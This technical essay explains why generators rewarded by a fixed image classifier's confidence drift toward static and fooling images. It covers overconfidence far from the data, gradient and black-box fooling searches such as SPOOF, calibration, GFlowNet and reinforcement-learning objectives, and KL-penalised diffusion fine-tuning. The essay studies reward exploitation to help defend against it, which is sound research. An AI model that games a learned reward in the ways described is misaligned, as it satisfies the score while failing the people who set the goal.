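Kang and colleagues found that predictions consistently tended to move closer to a constant as test inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, across eight datasets of images and text. With the cross-entropy loss, that constant is roughly the share of each class in the training data. For ten balanced classes, the classifier would assign a probability of about 0.1 to each, which is the opposite of overconfidence.

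Kang and colleagues traced the drift to the network's internal features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In the later layers, unfamiliar inputs produced features that fitted the layer's weights less well, so the signal shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input, and came close to the class shares. They also proved a version of this for simplified deep ReLU networks with two classes. There, the output stays large only if the features keep a component along a single direction in each layer.

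This finding is compatible with the theorem of Hein and colleagues because the two concern different inputs. The theorem follows a ray along which inputs grow ever larger, while Kang and colleagues' theory covers inputs of limited size. Their experiments also average over whole datasets that nobody had optimised for confidence. They make an exception for adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to mislead the network. Most foreign images do not lie along the narrow direction in their theorem, but a search for high scores favours images that do, which suggests why the exception exists.

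Pearce and colleagues give a similar explanation in terms of the last layer alone. They summarise it in an approximate formula for a classifier with $K$ classes:

$$\text{confidence} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\,e^{-s\left(\frac{1}{K-1} + m\right)}}$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the final features, and $m$, between −1 and 1, measures how well their pattern matches that of the best-fitting class. The formula assumes that the classes are evenly spread in the last layer and that the features match the other classes equally badly. With ten classes, strong features in a familiar pattern ($s = 10$, $m = 1$) give a confidence of 0.9999. The confidence falls to 0.76 if the pattern is familiar but weak ($s = 3$), and to 0.87 if the features are strong but their combination is unusual ($m = 0.3$).

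Both quantities tend to be lower for images unlike the training data, because these images lack the features that distinguish the classes or combine them in unusual ways. But the formula uses only these two quantities, so the classifier is confident about any image for which both are high, whatever else the image contains.

### Partial features

Pearce and colleagues searched random images for those that came closest to meeting this requirement. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white and trained a convolutional network on the result. Then they drew more than 100 million of the $2^{81}$ possible patterns at random and picked out the ones the network classified most confidently as each digit. These patterns were noisy, but all contained fragments that resembled the digit. This fits the conclusion Nguyen and colleagues drew from their evolved images, that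 a few distinguishing features are enough for high confidence without the rest of the object.

Such shortcuts can give a foreign image the same final features as a real one, and no score computed from those features can then distinguish the two. To estimate the effect of this overlap, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on each of five datasets, using the other four as foreign images, and compared ordinary confidence with a model of where the real data lie in the last layer. The overlap lowered AUROC by an average of 7.4 points. Softmax extrapolation, in which the network maps foreign images to parts of the last layer where confidence is at least as high as on real data, lowered it by 4.2 points.

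The results behind this average differed by dataset. Overlap was the larger problem for the three sets of colour images, while for MNIST and a similar set of clothing images extrapolation did several times more harm than overlap. Neither problem had much effect on networks pretrained on ImageNet, but their test sets (satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers and bean leaves) look so different from one another that the task may simply have been easy.

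The more recent *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) finds that the features of larger networks contain information that the confidence leaves out. The classifiers it studies include ViT-B/16, a transformer with 768 numbers in its last feature layer. Around any given image, small movements along one direction in this 768-dimensional space change the confidence, while small movements along the other 767 leave it unchanged to a first approximation. This is true of any single score computed from 768 features, so it does not measure how bad the classifier is.

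In experiments, Shin and Kim removed the main directions of variation from the features and measured how far the remainder lay from training images of the predicted class. Adding this distance to the confidence helped rank correct predictions above mistakes. The combined score was at least as good as confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual photographs. The gains were small where confidence already worked well, and the tests concerned misclassified photographs rather than noise. Even so, a reward based only on confidence lacks this information about how typical an image is of its class.

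### Small changes that add up

Partial features explain the fooling images in which a viewer can find a trace of the class. The large number of pixels explains the ones that look like pure static.

Within one linear region, the gap between two logits is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose two classes fit a 28 by 28 image equally well, and each of its 784 pixels has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 in the gap. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in a random direction moves the gap by about 0.28, because most of the changes cancel out, and the confidence is then only 0.57. If every change favours the first class, the contributions add up to 7.84 and the confidence reaches 0.9996. Both altered images differ from the original by the same amount per pixel, and to a person the changes may look like the same grey speckle.

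Low confidence on random noise offers little protection against a search for high-confidence inputs. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and changed each pixel by at most 0.3 to raise the classifier's confidence. The average confidence of their MNIST classifier rose from 0.463 to 1.000, and the classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers also reached 1.000. The altered images had no structure resembling a digit or a photograph. The MNIST classifier was almost always more confident on a real digit than on unaltered noise, but it was more confident on a real digit than on altered noise in only 3% of random pairs.

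*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports the same contrast for 14 image classifiers on real photographs. Confidence distinguished ordinary images from unfamiliar pictures of house numbers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.890. But when an attacker followed the gradient and changed each pixel by at most 2/255, which is hard to see, the AUROC was 0.370. With changes of up to 8/255 it fell to 0.023, so the classifiers were nearly always more confident in an attacked image than in a clean one.

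Zhao and colleagues search for inputs far from the training data about which a particular classifier is confident, using only the classifier, without a prior or any images. They define a distribution that favours images for which the classifier's probabilities are concentrated on few classes, and approximate it with a formula computed from the logits. They sample from it with Langevin dynamics, which follows the gradient in many small steps and adds a little noise at each one.

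A low average confidence on static is therefore little comfort, since a generator needs only some confident regions within its reach.

### Calibration on test data and confidence off the data

A common complaint about modern networks is that they are badly calibrated, and a developer might hope to solve the problem by calibrating the reward. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, $\hat{p}$ for its confidence and $y$ for the true class, Guo and colleagues require

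$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

$P$ is a probability over inputs drawn from the data distribution. Static almost never occurs in that distribution, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still give static a confidence of 1.

Some classifiers are nevertheless overconfident on test data. Guo and colleagues compared a small LeNet with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. The LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the larger network's confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration tended to get worse with more layers, wider layers and less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Late in training, the larger network's error on test images still fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less accurate, as measured by cross-entropy loss. In *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on protecting classifiers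 from being copied, the median confidence of a CIFAR-10 network was above 0.99999.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_T(c \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

Developers choose the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out data. The order of the classes for a given image stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Guo and colleagues found the method surprisingly effective on most of their datasets, but they assumed that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. The procedure uses no inputs from outside that distribution. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reports that earlier studies had found that calibration gets worse when the test images differ from the training images.

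Dividing by $T$ also does little to change which images earn a generator the highest reward. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a genuine image a logit gap of 6 and static a gap of 10. With $T = 2$, the gaps shrink to 3 and 5, and the confidences are 0.953 and 0.993. Both are lower than before, but the static still scores higher. With two classes, the images rank in the same order for every $T$. With more classes the order can change, but the argument about the ray still holds. A temperature of 5 reduces a gap of 10 to 2 and the confidence to 0.88, but the confidence is back at 0.99995 for an input five times further out. Hein and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling cannot prevent high confidence far from the data.

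Their own MNIST classifier reached an average confidence of 1.000 on altered noise, even though it was slightly less confident than accurate on test digits. It classified 99.49% of those digits correctly, with an average confidence of 99.1%. Matching averages don't establish full calibration, but they leave little overconfidence on test digits for a temperature to correct.

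## How training carries the generator off the data

### A target made mostly of static

A sampler can match its target distribution perfectly and still produce almost nothing but static, because most of the target's probability may lie on static. Counting the possible images shows how, and the count is simplest when every pixel is 0 or 1, as in PennyLane's *Binarized MNIST*, a version of MNIST. Each image is a string of 784 bits, so there are $2^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{236}$.

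Suppose that $10^{100}$ of these images look like a 3, and that the classifier gives all of them a confidence of 1. Suppose also that one in $10^{50}$ of the remaining images gets a confidence of 0.99, and the others get 0. Nobody has measured these numbers, and they serve only for the arithmetic. They imply that $10^{236}/10^{50} = 10^{186}$ images get a confidence of 0.99 without looking like a 3. Under reward-proportional sampling, the chance that a sample looks like a 3 is

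$$\frac{10^{100} \times 1}{10^{100} \times 1 + 10^{186} \times 0.99} \approx 10^{-86}$$

A developer would have to draw about $10^{86}$ samples to see a single 3. The average reward would be 0.99, so the developer could not detect the problem from the score.

The guesses can be badly wrong without changing the outcome. If $10^{150}$ images looked like a 3, or if static that the classifier confidently labels a 3 were $10^{50}$ times rarer than guessed, a real 3 would still appear only about once in $10^{36}$ samples.

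For genuine 3s to make up half the samples, the rewards of all the other images would have to add up to only $10^{100}$, an average confidence of $10^{100}/10^{236} = 10^{-136}$. On nearly every image, the logit for "3" would have to be about 313 below the logit for some other digit. No test on random images could confirm this. If a developer tested a billion random images and found none that the classifier confidently labeled "3", the true share of such images would probably be below three in a billion, but there could still be $10^{227}$ of them.

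The sampler must fail for at least one digit because softmax makes the ten confidences add up to 1 on every image. Summed over all images, the confidences total $10^{236}$, so at least one digit has a total of $10^{235}$ or more. If $10^{100}$ images look like that digit, they make up at most one sample in $10^{135}$, however good the classifier is. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) makes the related point that a class label covering a large part of image space must also cover many images that look like random noise.

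The imbalance grows with image size. There are $2^{8{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megapixel greyscale images, according to *Recomposed realities* (2025), and only a tiny fraction of them would resemble photographs.

### Raising the reward to a power

Even when the score is accurate, mediocre objects can be so numerous that a sampler rarely finds the best ones. *QGFN* (2024) gives the example of a million molecules with a reward of 0.9 and a dozen with a reward of 1. A reward-proportional sampler would find one of the dozen only about once in 75,000 samples. The usual remedy is to sample in proportion to $R(x)^\beta$ with $\beta$ well above 1. Here, a $\beta$ of about 108 would make the dozen best molecules half of the samples. However, a large $\beta$ makes training less numerically stable and reduces the variety of the samples.

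How well raising the reward to the power $\beta$ works depends on the ratio between the good and the bad rewards. With static at 0.99 and genuine 3s at 1, $\beta$ must be about 20,000 to offset a factor of $10^{86}$. By comparison, *On some methodological aspects of generative flow networks* (Vetrov, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2025) shows results for exponents between 4 and 16 on a molecule task. At 16, each static image would keep 85% of its weight. If the static scored 0.9999, $\beta$ would have to be about two million. If it scored the same as the 3s, no power would help, and if it scored higher, raising $\beta$ would increase its share.

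Such a large power would also discard most genuine handwriting, because real 3s do not all score exactly 1. At a $\beta$ of 20,000, a 3 with a confidence of 0.98 would be about $10^{175}$ times less likely than one with a confidence of 1.

Other methods also make the sampler greedier. *QGFN* adds a second network that estimates how much reward each construction step will lead to, and one version rules out steps with low estimates. On a molecule task, this raised the average reward from 0.780 to 0.969 without making the molecules more alike. *Local Search GFlowNets* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) takes finished objects apart and rebuilds them to look for similar objects with higher rewards. Both methods help only if a higher reward means a better object. In the *QGFN* task, the reward is itself a model's prediction of how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. If the reward came from a classifier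 that scores static near 1, greedier sampling would only find static faster.

### Ties at the top of a saturated score

GFlowNet training and reward maximisation differ in how they treat the number of high-scoring images. Vetrov and colleagues describe an equivalence, which they credit to Tiapkin and colleagues, between GFlowNet training and reinforcement learning with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread. If the sampler sets the pixels in a fixed order, it maximises

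$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\log R(x)] + H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy. For a generator that produces $N$ images equally often, $H(p) = \log N$. Under the assumptions above, a generator that produces all the genuine 3s has an entropy of 230, and one that produces all the confident static has an entropy of 428. Switching from the 3s to the static costs 0.01 in log-reward and gains 198 in entropy.

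Reward maximisation has no entropy term, so the number of static images gives them no direct advantage. A single genuine 3 with a confidence of 1 earns a higher expected reward than any variety of static at 0.99. But static can easily score 1 too, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds the confidence to exactly 1 once the target class's logit is about 17 above that of its only serious rival. All images past that point earn the same reward, so the reward no longer favours a genuine 3 over static.

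*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) reports images for every class of MNIST and CIFAR-10 that people could not recognise but that classifiers assigned to the requested class with 100% confidence. The search for each image started from random noise, followed the classifier's gradient and kept all pixels within the valid range.

Hein and colleagues' digit classifier was more confident on average about altered noise than about real test digits. With that confidence as the reward, a generator that produced the altered noise would earn more on average than one that copied the test digits exactly.

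Saturation also changes the target of reward-proportional sampling, because images with tied rewards must be sampled with equal probability. Atanackovic and Bengio point out that a constant reward is not trivial to fit, since the sampler has to cover the whole space evenly. In their tests on 72,296 small graphs, a constant reward was only slightly easier to fit than rewards that depended on a graph's structure.

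### Confidence, log-confidence or logit

A developer can use the confidence, its logarithm or the logit as the reward. With two classes and a logit gap $g$, the confidence is $s = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. The table shows how fast each reward rises as $g$ increases.

| Reward | Slope in $g$ | At $s = 0.001$ | At $s = 0.5$ | At $s = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, $s$ | $s(1-s)$ | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
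| Log-confidence, $\log s$ | $1-s$ | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| Logit gap, $g$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Plain confidence has almost no gradient on bad images, so a generator may stall before it has learned anything. Log-confidence gives a strong gradient from the start. Both gradients nearly vanish once the classifier is confident, which leaves little signal for changing the image further, whatever it looks like. The logit gap never saturates, so it can still rank most images that the other two rewards score almost equally. However, it favours the image with the most extreme logits, which need not be the one most like a 3.

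Researchers who visualise what classifiers have learned have long preferred to maximise the logit rather than the confidence. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) explains that an image can gain confidence in one class by lowering the scores of the others, and reports that maximising confidence gave less distinct pictures. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) also maximises the logit, for three convolutional networks and a transformer. But the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* suggests that the poor pictures may have come from difficulty in optimising confidence, and not from the other classes' logits. It reports that maximising log-confidence works well in practice, even though log-confidence also includes those logits. The slopes in the table fit this explanation, because only plain confidence has a tiny slope at the start.

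According to the survey, an image that strongly activates the output for "hartebeest", an antelope, also tends to activate "impala", sometimes more strongly. A generator rewarded only with the hartebeest logit could therefore earn a high reward for images that the classifier labels impalas. None of the three forms includes $p(x)$, and the clearer pictures in this research usually also depend on a penalty that favours natural-looking images.

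### Following the gradient

If the generator's output is differentiable, training can pass the classifier's gradient straight back to the generator's weights. For an image $x$ produced with weights $\theta$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}$$

The first factor depends only on the classifier and the current image. For each pixel, it gives how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The second factor shows which pixel changes the generator can make by adjusting its weights.

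A small step that begins to draw the stroke of a 3 may raise the classifier's score more than a random step would. But the generator's training follows the direction that raises the score fastest, and nothing in the classifier's training ensures that this direction draws the stroke.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give an example of such a direction. They trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. When they changed every pixel by 0.25, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%. The pattern of changes had no obvious connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

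Because small changes to many pixels add up, a faint pattern that matches the classifier's weights can outweigh much stronger features of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography".

In a linear classifier, the pattern that raises the score most is the same for every image, so a generator could learn it once and add it to everything it produces. A deep network is linear only within limited regions, so the best pattern varies between images, but nearby images may share one.

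### Search without gradients

Hiding the classifier's gradients does not prevent the failure. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) used a search that needs only the classifier's confidence in one class. The search starts from a black image. At each step it sets one colour channel of a random pixel to a random value, choosing the channel at random too, and keeps the change if the confidence rises. The researchers ran 50,000 steps for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes on AlexNet, the residual network ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

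They also repeated the older experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, including the evolution of raw pixels. The table gives median confidence over all classes.

| Classifier | Pixel evolution, 8,000 queries per class | Pixel evolution, 50,000 queries per class | SPOOF, 50,000 queries per class | Pixels changed by SPOOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% |
| ResNet-50 | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% |
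| ViT-B/16 | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% |

In the original experiment, raw pixels reached a median of only 21.59% on AlexNet. Gupta and colleagues found a similar figure with the same number of queries, but nearly 100% with about six times as many and a larger population, so the original score was low because the search was short. Newer designs are not necessarily more resistant, as the transformer was the easiest of the three to fool.

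The search can find images as rare as one in $10^{50}$, which random guessing would never find, because it can improve an image one pixel at a time. The classifier gives every image a numerical score, and even two terrible images usually score slightly differently. Comparing the scores before and after changing one pixel shows whether the change helps, which crudely measures one entry of the gradient. Over thousands of comparisons, the accepted changes add up to a higher score. If the classifier returned only its top label, most single-pixel changes would leave the output the same, so the search could not tell whether they helped.

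Reinforcement learning extracts the same kind of information for a whole generator. A common method relies on the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x)\big]$$

where $b$ is a constant, often the average reward. Samples that score above average become more likely and the others less likely. The formula uses the value of $r(x)$ but not its gradient, so it works even when the generator makes discrete choices, such as black or white for each pixel. GFlowNet training also needs only the value of the reward.

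A generator can exploit a classifier without representing it or intending to deceive it. The SPOOF program produces fooling images using only an image, a source of random numbers and a comparison between two scores. In a trained generator, the update rule serves the same purpose as the comparison.

### The starting point

A generator with random weights begins by producing something like static. If it set each pixel by tossing a coin, then under the earlier assumptions it would produce $10^{86}$ static images that the classifier confidently labels as a 3 for every genuine 3, though in practice it would produce neither by chance. Training would move it from static with low scores to static with higher scores. Once the classifier's confidence was close to 1, the reward could barely rise further, so training would do little to turn the static into handwriting.

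GFlowNets face a version of this problem even when the reward is accurate. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) reports that samplers start out spreading their probability widely, and that the main practical difficulty is getting them to produce fewer low-reward objects. In a large space, a sampler cannot visit every object, so it has to generalise from those it has visited. For a digit sampler trained from scratch, those would all be images of static.

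The starting point also affects searches for single images. According to the feature visualisation survey, starting from a random image often produces meaningless high-frequency patterns, while starting from a real photograph can produce an image that looks almost the same but gets a different label, such as a school bus that the classifier labels "ostrich". In both cases the search can stop close to its start, because there are regions near both static and photographs where the classifier is confident.

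With some rewards, the starting point can even determine which class a sample ends up in. The "one-hot loss" in *Robustness and Diversity Seeking Data-Free Knowledge Distillation* (2020), like the confidence term that Chen and colleagues used, favours whichever class the classifier already ranks first. If a sample of static scores slightly higher as an 8 than as anything else, training on this loss increases the classifier's confidence that it is an 8.

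A pretrained generator starts out producing samples that resemble the data. If it produces all ten digits and the reward is the classifier's confidence in "3", the easiest early gains come from producing more 3s and fewer ambiguous ones, so raising the score also serves the intended goal. Once nearly every sample is a clear 3, the remaining gains may come from faint patterns that raise the confidence from 0.99 to 0.9999. The generator then gradually drifts away from the data, unless a constraint such as a KL penalty keeps it near its starting point.

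How fast the generator drifts also depends on the training method. Reinforcement learning from samples can only reinforce images that the generator sometimes produces, and a good digit generator almost never produces static. Passing the classifier's gradient back through the pixels can introduce a pattern that no earlier sample contained.

For a reward-proportional sampler, a pretrained start can hide the flaw in the target. Trajectory balance, a standard GFlowNet loss, takes a simple form when the sampler sets pixels in a fixed order:

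$$\big(\log Z_\theta + \log p(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2$$

Here $Z_\theta$ is the sampler's learned estimate of the total reward. Suppose a pretrained sampler produces each of the $10^{100}$ genuine 3s equally often and estimates the total as $10^{100}$. The true total is about $10^{186}$, but the loss is zero on every image the sampler produces, so training on those images doesn't reveal that the static is missing.

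*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) gives a bound that shows how long this can last. The number of samples needed to learn the target grows with the largest ratio between an object's probability under the target and the probability that training samples it. That ratio is enormous for static that a pretrained sampler hardly ever produces. The sampler's images stay recognisable because it has failed to learn its target. Techniques that make a sampler explore more widely normally help it find missing regions of high reward, but here they would make it more likely to produce static.

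### Static, dots and textures

Gupta and colleagues compared fooling images that three search methods produced for the same class and the same three classifiers. Evolving raw pixels gave dense noise, evolving pattern-producing networks gave regular designs, and SPOOF gave scattered dots on black. So the images looked different because each method builds them differently. Nguyen and colleagues had also noted that gradient ascent on AlexNet produced a different kind of image than their two evolutionary methods did.

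Changing each pixel independently tends to produce static, because a change is kept if it raises the score, whether or not it fits the neighbouring pixels. In a pattern-producing network, one change alters the whole image in a regular way. Many image generators are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position, so a detail that raises the score can appear all over the image and look like a repeated texture.

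Part of the repetition comes from the classifier. The feature visualisation survey describes images made for "bell pepper" with several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. Adding another patch of shiny green skin easily raises the score, whereas arranging the patches into a single pepper requires coordinated changes across the image.

Searching through the inputs of a pretrained image generator gives much more coherent pictures. In one method the survey describes, the search adjusts 4,096 numbers that the generator turns into an image, so each step changes many pixels together. But the generator had learned from real photographs, so the natural colours and shapes in its pictures come from a learned prior as well as from the architecture.

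*Conditional Generative Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (2021) describes a generator that learned from a fixed CIFAR classifier, without real images, and produced images to train a student classifier. A small architectural choice, how the class label was combined with the generator's random input, affected both the images and how well students learned from them. Appending the label to the input gave images that readily showed prominent features of the class. Multiplying the two gave images that tended to look weird, but students learned better from them.

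## Adding a model of the data to the reward

By Bayes' rule, the images that the developer wants follow a distribution proportional to $p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$, and confidence supplies only the first factor. If a pretrained generator stands in for $p(x)$, the distribution to aim for is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{\text{prior}(x)\,p(c \mid x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_x \text{prior}(x)\,p(c \mid x)$$

Here $Z$ is the classifier's average confidence in "3" over images sampled from the prior. A developer can estimate it from a few thousand samples. If the prior produces all ten digits equally often and the classifier is accurate on them, $Z$ is about 0.1.

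Rejection sampling draws from $p^*$ without training. The developer draws an image from the prior and keeps it with a probability equal to the classifier's confidence, so an image with a confidence of 0.98 is kept 98% of the time. Getting one image that is kept takes $1/Z$ draws on average.

### A limit on off-data samples

Suppose the developer draws 10,000 images from the prior, and 10 of them (0.1%) lie off the data. With $Z = 0.1$, about 1,000 images survive. At worst, the classifier gives all 10 off-data images a confidence of 1, so they all survive and make up about 1% of the remaining images.

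The general argument is just as short. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of the prior's samples that lie off the data. Since confidence never exceeds 1, the off-data share of $p^*$ is

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x\ \text{off the data}} \text{prior}(x)\,p(c \mid x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x\ \text{off the data}} \text{prior}(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{Z}$$

This bound holds however the classifier behaves off the data. When images are sampled in proportion to the reward alone, most samples are static because there are so many static images. Once a prior is added, the total probability it gives to static images matters instead of their number.

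The bound is weaker for rare classes. Suppose one in 1,000 of the prior's samples belongs to the requested class, and another one in 1,000 lies off the data. If the classifier gives both groups a confidence of 1 and everything else 0, half of the resulting samples lie off the data. A poor prior causes the same problem, because the argument applies to any defect in its samples. If 5% of the prior's digits are malformed, up to half of the resulting digits could be malformed when $Z$ is 0.1.

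### When the KL penalty is too weak

With a KL penalty of strength $a$, the best possible generator is the tilted distribution, $\text{prior}(x)\,e^{r(x)/a}/Z$. Comparing an artefact with a real image under this distribution gives

$$\frac{p^*(\text{artefact})}{p^*(\text{real})} = \frac{\text{prior}(\text{artefact})}{\text{prior}(\text{real})} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{r(\text{artefact}) - r(\text{real})}{a}\right)$$

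The reward multiplies an artefact's probability relative to a real image's by $e^{\Delta/a}$, where $\Delta$ is the artefact's score minus the real image's. The table shows this factor for several values of $a$ when the reward is plain confidence, real images score 0.9 and artefacts score 1.0. It also shows the resulting share of artefacts if they make up one in a billion of the prior's samples.

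| Penalty strength $a$ | Gain of an artefact over a real image | Artefacts among the trained generator's samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 3 in a billion |
| 0.01 | 22,000 | 0.002% |
| 0.005 | $5 \times 10^8$ | 33% |
| 0.004 | $7 \times 10^{10}$ | 99% |

Halving $a$ squares the gain, so the change is abrupt. A developer who lowers $a$ step by step in search of a higher reward may see no artefacts for many steps, then find that almost every output is one. The average reward would rise from 0.9 to nearly 1, which the developer could mistake for progress.

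The rarity of artefacts under the prior does little to prevent them, because the penalty grows only logarithmically with rarity. If the generator moves all of its probability onto a set of images that makes up a share $q$ of the prior's samples, the penalty is at least $a \log(1/q)$. With $q$ at one in a billion and $a = 0.005$, this minimum is 0.104, about equal to the 0.1 gained in reward. If the artefacts were a thousand times rarer, it would rise by only 0.035.

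With plain confidence, the score gap can't exceed 1, so an artefact's gain over a real image can't exceed $e^{1/a}$. At $a = 0.005$ this limit is about $10^{87}$, which still protects against artefacts that the prior makes less probable than a real image by more than that factor. With log-confidence, an artefact can gain at most $(1/s)^{1/a}$ over a real image with confidence $s$. For $s = 0.9$ this limit is only 1.11 at $a = 1$, the setting that matches Bayes' rule, but it is about $1.4 \times 10^9$ at $a = 0.005$.

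A reward based on logits has no such ceiling. Two images with logit gaps of 10 and 60 over the only rival class differ in confidence by less than 0.0001, but if the logit gap is the reward, the second gains a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, over the first at $a = 1$. This is a practical concern because Hein and colleagues showed that logit gaps in ReLU networks can keep growing as an input moves away from the data.

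### Relative trajectory balance

Rejection sampling is too wasteful when $Z$ is small, so developers train a generator to sample from $p^*$ directly. A diffusion model reaches an image through a path $\tau$ of many denoising steps. The probability of one path is easy to compute, as the product of the probabilities of its steps, but the probability of the final image is hard to compute because it is a sum over all the paths that lead to it.

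Venkatraman and colleagues avoid the sum with a loss function defined on single paths, which they call relative trajectory balance. If $x$ is the image at the end of path $\tau$ and $R(x)$ is the reward, here the confidence, the loss is

$$\left(\log \frac{Z_\theta\; p(\tau)}{\text{prior}(\tau)\,R(x)}\right)^2$$

where $Z_\theta$ is a learned estimate of $Z$. A loss of zero on every path means that $Z_\theta\,p(\tau) = \text{prior}(\tau)\,R(x)$. Adding this up over all paths that end in $x$ gives $Z_\theta\,p(x) = \text{prior}(x)\,R(x)$, so the trained generator samples from exactly the distribution that Bayes' rule requires.

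Training starts from a copy of the prior. Suppose $Z_\theta$ is 0.1 and the copy still gives a path the same probability as the prior. If the path ends in an image with a confidence of 1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.1, and training raises the path's probability towards ten times its original value. If the image has a confidence of 0.001, the fraction is 100, and training lowers the path's probability towards a hundredth of its original value.

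In the toy problem with 25 clusters of points, the prior weighted all the clusters equally, but the target did not. Relative trajectory balance recovered the target, while REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, missed some clusters even with a KL penalty.

The mismatched reward that Deleu and colleagues identified as the cause of this failure probably arose because "reward" means different things in the two fields. A GFlowNet reward $R$ corresponds to a reinforcement learning reward of $a \log R$. Venkatraman and colleagues gave REINFORCE $R$ itself, so the best it could do was learn a distribution proportional to $\text{prior}(x)\,e^{R(x)/a}$, which differs from the target. With $a = 1$, the probability of a cluster with $R = 10$ relative to one with $R = 1$ should increase by a factor of 10. Under the wrong reward, it increases by a factor of $e^9$, about 8,100, and the cluster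 with $R = 1$ nearly disappears.

In their corrected run of REINFORCE, Deleu and colleagues also trained on the same exploratory paths as the rival method and moved the KL penalty into the reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reward. But the formula, which does not depend on the experiment, shows that even a perfect algorithm would have missed the target with the original reward.

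Their proof that the new loss was already known in reinforcement learning takes one line. With $R(x) = e^{r(x)/a}$, multiplying the logarithm in the loss by $-a$ gives

$$r(x) + a \log \frac{\text{prior}(\tau)}{p(\tau)} - a \log Z_\theta$$

Trust-PCL's loss squares this quantity, with $a \log Z_\theta$ as the estimate of the value of the starting state. The two losses therefore differ only by a factor of $a^2$. When the generator trains on its own samples, the gradient also matches that of REINFORCE with a KL penalty, apart from the scale and the constant subtracted from the reward.

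### Tests with classifiers as the reward

Venkatraman and colleagues trained one generator for each MNIST digit and each CIFAR-10 class. They also trained one generator for even digits and one for odd digits, each rewarded with the classifier's highest confidence among its five digits.

They compared four other methods. DDPO is reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and DPOK adds one. DPS and LGD-MC don't change the diffusion model's weights, and instead use the classifier's gradient to steer each sample as it forms. Each cell below lists, in order: the average log-confidence, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to real images of the class, and the diversity of the samples. Lower is better for FID, and higher is better for the other two.

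| Method | MNIST, single digits | MNIST, even or odd | CIFAR-10, single classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | −2.16 / 1.29 / 0.161 | −1.23 / 1.15 / 0.171 | −3.60 / 0.74 / 0.274 |
| LGD-MC | −2.14 / 1.29 / 0.160 | −1.17 / 1.14 / 0.160 | −3.10 / 0.74 / 0.274 |
| DDPO | −0.0015 / 1.58 / 0.135 | −0.00000000009 / 1.80 / 0.131 | −0.0003 / 1.77 / 0.158 |
| DPOK | −0.14 / 1.21 / 0.144 | −0.08 / 1.25 / 0.163 | −2.44 / 0.53 / 0.242 |
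| Relative trajectory balance | −0.17 / 1.18 / 0.147 | −0.18 / 1.18 / 0.168 | −2.16 / 0.47 / 0.244 |

On all three tasks, DDPO achieved the highest confidence but the worst FID and the lowest diversity. The two methods with a KL penalty differ much less. On CIFAR-10 their FIDs are 0.47 and 0.53, with a standard deviation across classes of about 0.15 for each. Deleu and colleagues' equivalence result suggests the difference should be small, since these generators trained on their own samples. They also note that the released code used plain REINFORCE for the reinforcement learning baselines, without the limits on update size that DDPO and DPOK normally include. The table is therefore good evidence that a penalty helps, but it gives little basis for choosing between algorithms.

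Relative trajectory balance did not fully fit its target on CIFAR-10. The average log-confidence of −2.16 corresponds to a typical confidence of about 0.12, although a few bad samples can lower this average a lot. The target $p^*$ weights every image by its confidence, so images with very low confidence should hardly ever appear in samples from it. The generator was probably still producing some images of other classes.

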